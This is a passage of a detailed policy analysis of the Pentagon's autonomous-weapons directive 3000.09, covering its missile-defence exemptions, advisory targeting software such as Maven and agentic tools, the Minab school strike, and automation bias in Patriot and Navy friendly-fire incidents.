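The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries. The original directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), did not allow a waiver to remove the legal review. The 2023 version has no such limit, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to review the legality of their weapons. The waiver provision does not cover that paragraph or the rules on testing and human judgment. A weapon that gets a waiver must still meet those rules, but the three officials do not check whether it does.

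The Congressional Research Service lists three reporting duties that Congress has added. Within 30 days of any change to the directive, the defense secretary must tell the defense committees and explain the reasons. The secretary must also report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

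Outsiders know little about how the review works in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to undergo it. Breaking Defense concluded that either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or the Pentagon had waived it. Patriot and other systems with automatic modes had already been in service for decades, so the spokesperson's answer does not show that the United States had no autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would no longer comment on the process for any particular weapon.

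Under the 2023 directive, procurement guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon is exempt. They should do this both before development and before fielding. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish those documents.

### The exemption for urgent defence

The second question on the flow chart matters most for missile defence. The full paragraph behind it sets five conditions:

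- An operator supervises the weapon and can stop it.
- The weapon selects and engages only materiel, meaning equipment rather than people.
- The purpose is "local defense".
- The weapon is intercepting an attempted attack that is either time-critical or a saturation attack.
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a platform, such as a ship, with personnel on board.

The directive defines neither "local" nor "time-critical", and it does not define "installation" either.

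The condition about materiel protects people less than it may seem to, because materiel can have people inside. Breaking Defense pointed out that enemy tanks usually do, and so do many aircraft, including the British Tornado and the American F-18 that Patriot units shot down in 2003. The 2012 exemption instead excluded weapons that selected "humans as targets", but that wording would not clearly have protected those crews either.

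The older exemption was also narrower in that it covered only the static defence of manned installations and the "onboard defense" of manned platforms. The 2023 version added networked defence, in which the weapon may be away from the installation it protects. This suits a modern air defence network, where one unit's launcher may protect another unit's base.

But the operator may then be far away as well. Breaking Defense concluded that if the network failed and nobody was on site, the new rule would still let the weapon fire. That may be wrong, because an operator-supervised weapon must allow operators to intervene even after a failure, and the directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure. A weapon that nobody can reach arguably no longer meets that requirement, but the directive does not state what the weapon should do at that point. The 2012 version did so only for semi-autonomous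 weapons on unmanned platforms, which were not to select new targets by themselves after losing contact. The 2023 version omits that sentence.

### A ship's gun, a Patriot battery and an interceptor in orbit

The exemption fits some interception systems much better than others:

| Condition | Phalanx gun on a crewed ship | Patriot in automatic mode | Space-based interceptor defending the country |
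|---|---|---|---|
| Operator can stop it | Yes | Yes | Only with enough time and a working link |
| Fires on equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Yes, against an incoming missile | Yes for ballistic missiles, doubtful for one slow drone | Yes |
| Local defence | Yes | Yes for a nearby base | Doubtful |
| Protects a staffed installation or crewed platform | Yes | Yes for a base, unclear for a city | Unclear |

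The Phalanx gun clearly qualifies for the exemption because it sits on the ship it protects, the crew is on board and can turn it off, and an anti-ship missile leaves very little time to respond. The exemption depends on this use. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon outside the exemption, so a captain could not set the same gun to pick out and attack targets on shore without that approval.

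On an uncrewed ship, the gun would come under the third question on the flow chart instead. The exemption in that question does not mention local defence, time-critical attacks or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depends heavily on the word "defending", since almost any weapon on a drone in enemy territory could be described as defending it.

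Patriot's automatic mode is also exempt under both versions of the directive, according to Breaking Defense. The exemption seems right for a battery protecting an air base from ballistic missiles. In the earlier calculation, a short-range missile left an officer 20 seconds, which is time-critical in the ordinary sense. A single slow drone left more than five minutes, so automatic fire against it would be much harder to justify under the exemption. The exemption would cover automatic fire against three hundred drones at once, because that would be a saturation attack.

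It is less clear whether a city counts as an "installation", because the word usually means a base or a group of facilities. Lawyers might point to a headquarters or port inside the city, or argue that the word covers any defended site. The directive does not specify whether cities count, even though protecting them is one of the main uses of a Patriot battery.

The exemption from senior review also covers modified weapons whose intended use stays within its terms. The Army could therefore replace Patriot's hand-written identification rules with a learned model without an under secretary's approval, as long as it used the battery for the same kind of defence. It would still have to test the new software and review its legality.

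The interceptor in orbit easily meets some of the conditions, since its target is a missile and a boost phase of a few minutes is plainly time-critical. The first condition, supervision, is harder to meet. An operator might have no time to decide before launch but could perhaps stop the interceptor in flight, if the designers include a way to abort and the radio link works. Without both, the interceptor fails this condition, even if its use counts as "local".

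"Local" can be read as a limit on where the weapon fights. On that reading, an interceptor that hits a North Korean missile in its boost phase would not qualify, because it does so near North Korea, thousands of kilometres from anything it is protecting in the United States.

The word "local" may instead limit what the weapon protects to a particular place rather than a whole region. The 2023 changes support this reading, because the weapon no longer has to be at the installation. A distant interceptor could then qualify if it were protecting a particular base. But a missile's impact point keeps moving while its engine burns, so the interceptor may have to set off before anyone knows which place it is protecting. The Pentagon's lawyers could reply that the country contains many staffed installations and that a shield over all of them protects each one. If that were enough, though, it is hard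 to see what "local" would exclude.

The flow chart leaves out the word "local". A programme manager who used only the chart could more easily answer yes for Golden Dome, but would still have to explain how a whole country counts as an installation. The directive presents the chart as an aid, so the full paragraph should prevail where the two differ.

The directive is therefore better read as requiring both senior approvals, or a waiver, for an orbiting interceptor with an automatic mode. The Pentagon could avoid this requirement by buying semi-autonomous interceptors, which fire only at missiles an operator has selected. But General Guetlein wants a range of options up to full automation, and allowing 30 seconds for a decision would more than double the number of interceptors needed against solid-fuelled missiles.

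The senior officials reviewing the programme could approve full automation, but they would first have to be satisfied, among other things, that the interceptors' targeting logic accounts for the risk to a peaceful space launch. The public might not learn how they decided, because the Pentagon does not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

### What "appropriate" human judgment leaves open

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, and the phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither version. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite this nonexistent requirement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same correction before the 2023 revision.

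The confusion has continued inside the Pentagon. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The official may have meant that a person always decides to switch the weapon on. But "in the loop" usually means that the weapon waits for a person to approve each engagement. By that definition the statement is wrong, because Patriot's automatic mode does not wait for approval, and the directive exempts such a mode from senior review.

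Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, argues in its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) that neither version of the directive makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who determines it. The group also noticed that "will" had replaced "shall" in the requirement, which could make it sound less like an obligation. A Pentagon official told campaigners that the department had made the change for consistency.

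The US government says the vagueness is deliberate. In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it called "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of human judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

This answer is somewhat persuasive for missile defence. Requiring a person to approve every shot would make little difference against one slow drone, but could let several missiles through in an attack by ten ICBMs. However, the answer does not address who decides the level of human judgment. The directive names the officials who must check that level for weapons that need senior review, but for exempt weapons, which include many missile defences, the service that develops the weapon largely decides for itself.

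The directive's flexible standard would allow the Army to set definite figures for each weapon, but does not require it to. The Army could specify, for example, how many seconds an officer must have for each target and how large a raid must be before the battery may fire automatically. An officer who has two seconds to accept each recommendation might count as exercising appropriate judgment in one programme but not in another, and the public would have no figures for comparing the two.

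### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also deals with contracts that let companies restrict or disable military AI. The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to make sure AI is reliable and controllable. It does not specify which definitions, exemptions or approvals should change. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a human on the loop could meet that standard without approving any shot in advance.

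Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, feared that such a quick rewrite would shorten testing and reduce the role of human judgment. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting allied troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict or expel American forces. An air defence network would be an obvious target for such a trick, since it relies on radar to identify what to fire on. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after sending the letter.

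Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, but he also thought Congress should write the human role into law, which the Senate's defence bill would partly do.

Others wanted the rewrite to change the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed classifying any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them as an autonomous weapon system. Under that definition, Golden Dome's command network could need approval separately from the interceptors.

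The deadline was 3 September 2026. As of 6 December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is best treated as current policy. The Pentagon may have issued an update without announcing it, since the law requires notice to the congressional committees but not to the public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) described the Pentagon's plans for a new drone headquarters on 2 December without mentioning a revised directive, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

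Hegseth has tried to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. In a memo dated 28 September, he told officials to treat delays as operational risks. He also ordered a single process for clearing tested software to run on Pentagon networks, which is meant to take days or weeks instead of months (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*).

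A corrected version of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that officials must now record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the legal adviser of its counter-drone task force. The new copy also drops a line about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a "fielding review". The corrections removed other references to that deputy, so the deletion probably concerns who coordinates the review rather than whether it takes place.

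Vincent's two articles on the memo don't mention Directive 3000.09 or suggest that Hegseth changed the directive's senior approvals or waivers. The memo does put pressure on officials who handle other approvals. An official who refuses approval must now record the risk of inaction, but Vincent mentions no requirement to record the risk of approving too quickly.

Many anti-drone weapons can avoid senior review. A jammer is exempt if it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and a gun is exempt as semi-autonomous if it fires only at drones an operator has selected. A gun that selects its own targets is exempt only when intercepting attempted time-critical or saturation attacks. The drones that flew over Langley for 17 nights in 2023 would not clearly have qualified as either, because the base could not establish their purpose. Under the 2023 directive, a commander who wanted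 a gun to fire on such drones automatically would probably need senior approval or a waiver.

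## Whether the rules reach AI that advises but does not fire

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so software that only informs or recommends can influence a decision to kill without having to meet the directive's rules on testing, displays and human judgment. Software that picked out the Langley drones and recommended shooting them down might therefore have needed neither senior approval nor a waiver, even if the officer in charge accepted every recommendation.

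The size of this gap depends on what counts as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defines a weapon system broadly, as one or more weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. Patriot's engagement control station clearly fits, because the launchers cannot fire without it, so the directive applies to the station's software for ranking tracks. If the Army moved that software to a headquarters serving ships, batteries and aircraft, no single weapon would need it to fire. Its developers could then call it a planning tool, even though its code and advice had not changed.

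Armed forces now use AI to help choose targets, decide how much force to use and estimate the likely civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). They usually make these decisions before launching a weapon, the stage at which the directive's coverage is weakest.

### One recommendation through Maven

The main American example is Maven Smart System, a map-based platform that gathers intelligence, proposes targets and passes orders to weapons. Built mainly by the data company Palantir, it came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* estimates that the platform has roughly 80,000 users, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* reports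 that it is used by all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world.

A command might be looking for a mobile missile launcher hidden near a road. Destroying launchers on the ground leaves fewer missiles to intercept, so this kind of strike is also part of missile defence.

Maven first combines the data. The version at Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Such sources can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people had spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

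Computer-vision models then search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. An analyst can confirm or reject the label. A large language model can look for patterns across thousands of these detections, such as a vehicle that returns to the same shed every night, and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has filled this role.

Once a user selects the launcher as a target, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft, drones or missiles that could hit it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that operators click to approve or disapprove targets, prioritize them and send orders directly to weapons systems in a part of the platform called Target Workbench. They can then watch the result through the same sensors.

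The gain in speed is large. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The assessment that CSIS quotes for this comparison does not include an error rate. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Army leaders wanted units to be able to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If all 20 people in such a cell did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

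### Which rules apply at each step

The officer who approves the strike on the launcher is subject to the law of war, whatever software supplied the recommendation. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions to verify what they are hitting, and not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how staff carry out these duties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the joint targeting cycle among the commander's staff, the component forces and a coordination board. Staff develop and check targets, match them to weapons, obtain the commander's decision and assess the result. Doctrine is official guidance, but a commander may depart from it for good reason.

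| Step for the hidden launcher | Directive 3000.09 | Targeting doctrine and the law of war | Matters with no specific public rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven merges the data | Generally does not apply | Staff must check the intelligence they rely on | How old a record may be before the software flags it |
| A model labels the launcher | Generally does not apply | Analysts must check the target | The score at which a yellow box appears |
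| An algorithm ranks the weapons | Generally does not apply | Planners must consider which weapon would limit civilian harm | How the ranking trades speed against that harm |
| An officer approves | Relies on this decision to class the weapon | Both apply in full | The minimum time for a decision |
| The weapon flies and strikes | Applies if the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous | Both apply | The age of the data at the moment of impact |
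| Staff assess the strike | Generally does not apply | Doctrine requires an assessment | Whether the record shows what the AI proposed |

The directive classes a guided missile as semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, but the definition sets no requirement for how the operator makes that selection. The missile is in the same class whether the operator studied the options for an hour or took two seconds to click on the top recommendation.

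Some general rules do apply to advisory software. NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the directive's rewrite, also calls for military AI in general to be reliable and controllable. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) objects that the memorandum doesn't name an office to ensure this or fund the work. The paper adds that a Pentagon "Barrier Removal Board" can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and that the department wants new frontier models in use within 30 days of release.

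The Pentagon's research and engineering office has taken over from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as Maven's authorising official, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Authorising officials decide whether the security risk of running a system on military networks is acceptable. They could approve Maven as secure without knowing how often its yellow boxes are wrong.

### Agents that propose targets, and the new doctrine

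In the launcher example, a person still chose what to look for, but the Pentagon is now also automating some of that search. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a release from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), announces AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology, and the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project.

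The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". This is accurate in the directive's sense of "select" as long as a commander decides which target to engage, but it is less clear in the ordinary sense. If the agents examine 10,000 objects and present three, they have rejected the other 9,997 before the commander chooses. The commander can check those three for mistakes but has no easy way to notice a launcher that the agents left out. A missile defence crew would have the same difficulty noticing an incoming warhead that the software ranked too low to show.

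According to Just Security, agents that plan and carry out several steps do not fit clearly into any of the directive's categories. For example, an agent might send an unarmed drone back for a second look, update the target's position and propose a strike. The directive excludes both the unarmed drone and the software that directed it, so its requirements would begin only with the weapon, after the agent had completed these steps.

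Even the Pentagon may find it hard to keep track of such agents. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an intelligence security official from outside the programme said that many offices were starting to use agents and that staff could build their own. The official called monitoring each agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible.

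The targeting doctrine that applies where the directive doesn't is also changing. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 and opened the way to wider use of AI in designating targets. According to a Chinese-language summary from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), people initiate actions under current rules, but the doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs called the revision the result of a comprehensive multi-year study. These phrases have been translated, so the exact American wording may differ.

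"Initiates" could mean two things. The software might start a strike, with the weapon firing unless someone objects. No operator would then have selected the target, so the weapon would be autonomous under Directive 3000.09, and new doctrine could not remove the need for senior approval. Or the software might only nominate a target and start the paperwork, while an officer still approves the shot. The weapon would then remain semi-autonomous, and the directive would impose nothing new. Most of the growth in AI's role could happen in this second way.

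The revision should have little direct effect on interceptions, because air defence crews follow separate manuals, such as *FM 3-01*, and their own rules of engagement. It matters more for strikes on launchers before they fire.

### What the operator selected when the target scatters

The phrase "selected by an operator" is hard to apply when a target changes after approval. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive lists a particular formation of tanks as an example of a specific target group, so the swarm was semi-autonomous at launch. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for the tanks one by one.

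Perhaps the operator selected those particular vehicles. The swarm could then follow them, but it would have to identify a tank behind a barn as one of the originals. If the tanks scattered at 20 km/h as soon as the brigade saw them, after 20 minutes they could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres, which might also contain other units' vehicles. Perhaps the operator selected the formation as it stood, in which case that target no longer exists and someone must make a new decision. Or the selection might cover any tank in the area, which is a general class of target. The swarm would then be choosing individual targets itself, as an autonomous weapon does.

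According to Just Security, the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and the Pentagon should clarify the definition. The directive's limits on the time and area of an engagement suggest an answer. The original selection can reasonably stand if sensors have tracked each tank continuously, but if they lost the tanks, the swarm should request approval again or break off the attack. However, jamming can cut the link to the operator, so a commander who expects it has a reason to approve a wide area and a long time at the start.

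Advisory software complicates the case further, because the software may have defined the group instead of the operator. Suppose Maven labelled 12 vehicles as tanks and presented them as one formation, but one was an ambulance. An operator who approved the formation would also have selected the ambulance. The swarm would then be attacking what the operator had selected, and the mistake would lie in software that the directive doesn't cover.

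In missile defence, similarly, a long-range missile can separate into a warhead, a spent rocket stage and decoys after an officer has approved firing at it. Software then has to decide which object the interceptor should hit. These objects fit the idea of a specific target group quite well, since they all came from one launch and no bystander is likely to be flying among them. A group of 30 drones fits less clearly. If the drones spread out over a city after approval, one that leaves the group may pass close to a police helicopter, and the approval, given several minutes earlier, is little help in deciding which of the two to shoot.

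### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. An early strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Local authorities said the strike killed more than 170 civilians, most of them students, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) put the number of children killed at about 120. American officials told Reuters that the US military had probably played a role.

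American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, and Kane and Chaudhry cite a Pentagon total of 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, but that doesn't show how long anyone spent on each, because planners could have approved many targets before the war. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using AI tools to sift data. He said people always made the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

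None of this establishes that AI proposed the school as a target. Newsweek summarised press reports, citing American officials, that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), Palantir denies responsibility and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. A commentary in Global Security Review argues that AI is an unlikely cause. It argues that the system probably relied on old intelligence that missed how close the school was to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that people validated the strike using satellite images and intelligence reviews.

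The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek, so outsiders could not check these accounts against an official one. The accounts are at least partly compatible. Palantir's software could have worked as designed and accurately displayed an old record, while its users trusted the record too much because it appeared on the same map as live data. A visible warning about the record's age might have helped with such a mistake, but better image recognition would not have corrected it.

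Congress may not know much more than the public. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress did not have a detailed enough view to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he said. According to Tech Policy Press, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it replied that it was impossible to determine whether AI had been used.

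### Whether to treat the whole chain as a weapon

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Its concerns extended beyond weapons that choose their own targets to decision-support systems, which its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, mentioned by name. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told the commission AI can influence the decisions leading to a strike while one person remains formally responsible for the final decision.

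Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could spot and stop a wrong recommendation before it did harm. In her view, the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

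Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS would change the definition of an autonomous weapon system to include software in its own right, if it can both select and engage targets unaided. They argue that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, even though the software directing those weapons increasingly determines what they hit. Their main evidence is Ukraine, where drones carry out about 80% of strike missions and software called Delta connects drones, sensors and units. They don't want to slow the technology down, and they urge the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now because Russia is already learning from using it.

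The proposed definition would cover less advice than Bondar and Mande's argument suggests. It would exclude an agent that can only recommend a target, because that agent cannot engage it. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include almost any targeting advice. Maven is harder to classify because an officer has to approve each strike, but the platform can already send orders to weapons. Since the proposed definition refers to what an agent is "capable of", the Pentagon would have to decide whether software is capable of firing by itself if that would only require removing one approval step. This question largely does not arise under the current directive, which refers to how users intend to operate a weapon.

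Treating a whole platform as a weapon would also be difficult in practice. Maven now handles logistics and is taking on force readiness, supply chain and budget data, and it has a tool that lets users build functions on language models without writing code. The Pentagon is unlikely to want weapons testing for a change to a budget chart. Regulators would have to separate the functions that lead to a strike from the rest, and do so again as users built new ones.

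The opposing view is that existing law already covers advice because it applies to the people who act on it. Much of the legal framework for military AI comes from older law on who is responsible for a decision, according to a CNN report carried by ABC 17 News. Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula, the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between AI "supporting the kill chain" and AI "controlling the kill chain". On this view, a recommendation from Maven is like one from a human analyst, who can also be wrong. The officer must verify it as far as is feasible, and commanders are responsible for how their forces use it. NATO's principles on military AI, as quoted by the Australian Army website The Cove, require "clear human responsibility", which applies equally to advice and weapons.

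Command responsibility can apply to any tool, including one not yet invented. It works less well when everyone acted in good faith, because the law of war generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If a model gave a wrong label with high confidence and nothing on the screen suggested a problem, the officer and the commander who trusted the system may both have broken no law. Investigators also need records, and the Pentagon's reply about the strikes in Iraq suggests they may not exist. Command responsibility can give commanders a reason to demand good software, but it doesn't specify what engineers should test.

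Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that the people and the software should be evaluated together, because tests of a model alone reveal little about how people will use it under pressure and inside a military hierarchy. Either side could accept this, since a weapon-style test could include the crew, and a commander could use the results to judge how much checking a recommendation needs.

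The two positions would affect an interception differently. Suppose Golden Dome's command network recommends that a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode fire at track 14, and the officer has 20 seconds to decide. The directive already covers the battery but may not cover the network, which serves many weapons and is not part of any of them.

If the Pentagon treated the network as part of a weapon system, the directive's testing and display requirements would apply to its recommendations, and engineers would have to test each retrained model. As long as the network only recommended targets and officers selected them, it could be classed with semi-autonomous weapons and avoid the two senior reviews.

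A network that could also order the launch by itself would be an autonomous weapon under the CSIS definition. It would need both reviews unless the exemption for urgent local defence applied, and it may not, because the network might be protecting a base, a city and half the country at once. The Pentagon could then have exempt batteries under a command network that needed senior approval.

If the government instead relied on existing law, the software would face no new requirements. The officer would apply the identification criteria and rules of engagement, and the commander would answer for the result. This is probably enough for a ballistic missile heading towards a city, because the missile is plainly a military object and its path is good evidence of what it is. Aircraft are harder, since track 14 might be an airliner. The officer has a duty to take feasible precautions, but in 20 seconds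 can do little more than read the screen. An inquiry into a mistaken shot would have to look beyond the officer, to the commander who delegated the authority to fire and to whoever chose the score at which a track became a recommendation. If that person was a contractor's engineer, command responsibility would not apply to them.

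## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

An officer with the final say can prevent a mistaken shot only by noticing that the software is wrong, and people do this less reliably than approval procedures require. In the best-documented air defence accidents, crews believed false information from their equipment or misread equipment that was working. Experiments have found similar mistakes among people who were in no danger. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

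### What the Patriot crews saw in 2003

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew queried the aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft answers a coded radio signal, and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

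The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The battery could have queried the aircraft with a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the crew had not loaded the codes. The battery's main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

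The British board of inquiry also criticised the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. Engineers had based the criteria on missiles from around the world, which made them broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

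U.S. Central Command's investigators found no negligence. Its officials blamed the Tornado's transponder for the misidentification, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. The British account is more useful because a failed transponder explains why the Patriot crew got no answer, but not why they took the silence as confirmation of an attack.

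After the Tornado was shot down, commanders left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. A battery still shot down the US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. An officer ordered the launchers readied, and the battery automatically fired at a missile that did not exist. Hawley writes that radar interference had created the false track. The interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

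The officer's order had in effect been the decision to fire, so the shot could be stopped only while the interceptor was in flight. An Army board thought there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement in those seconds and recommended a reprimand. Hawley called this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The pilot's father, a former combat pilot, also said he did not hold them responsible, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

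The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary, concluded that Patriot's operating method suited the war poorly. The method was "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights. The board recommended new software, displays and training to give operators more control. It also judged the missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine interceptions confirmed and the ninth probable.

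Hawley put more weight on training. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced Patriot crews' training and experience and taught them set drills rather than how to question an ambiguous track. An Army briefing said that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to follow everything else in the air had "atrophied", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In 1992, Hawley had warned about over-reliance on automatic mode. A general later asked him how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley was discouraging, because he thinks people are very poor at watching a machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment.

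### Ships that fired on the wrong aircraft

More human control did not prevent a mistaken shootdown by the cruiser USS Vincennes. On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats, the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, and the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. But a naval expert told the American Homefront Project (2025) that the people watching the display thought they saw an F-14 fighter descending to attack them.

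A simple program that compared successive altitude readings would not have made that mistake. The crew probably made it because they expected an attack and had to combine readings from several consoles while under stress. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, argues that investigators who look only at the crew miss the earlier cause. Contractors often settle a system's design before its future operators can try it, and by the time those operators complain, changes cost too much. The study cites an estimate from military aviation that 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage. The Army fielded one early Patriot control panel even though it was so sensitive that, in Hawley's words, an insect could land on it and "change the settings".

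The best-explained recent case involved faulty equipment and a crew that failed to question it. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their aircraft carrier in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit, and the second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its investigation a year later.

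The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking ships in the area. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the jets were labeled "unknown" instead of "friendly" and that people on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. They also assumed that IFF and Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, were working. Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The IFF had failed repeatedly during the cruise, but The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that those on watch didn't know it was out of order.

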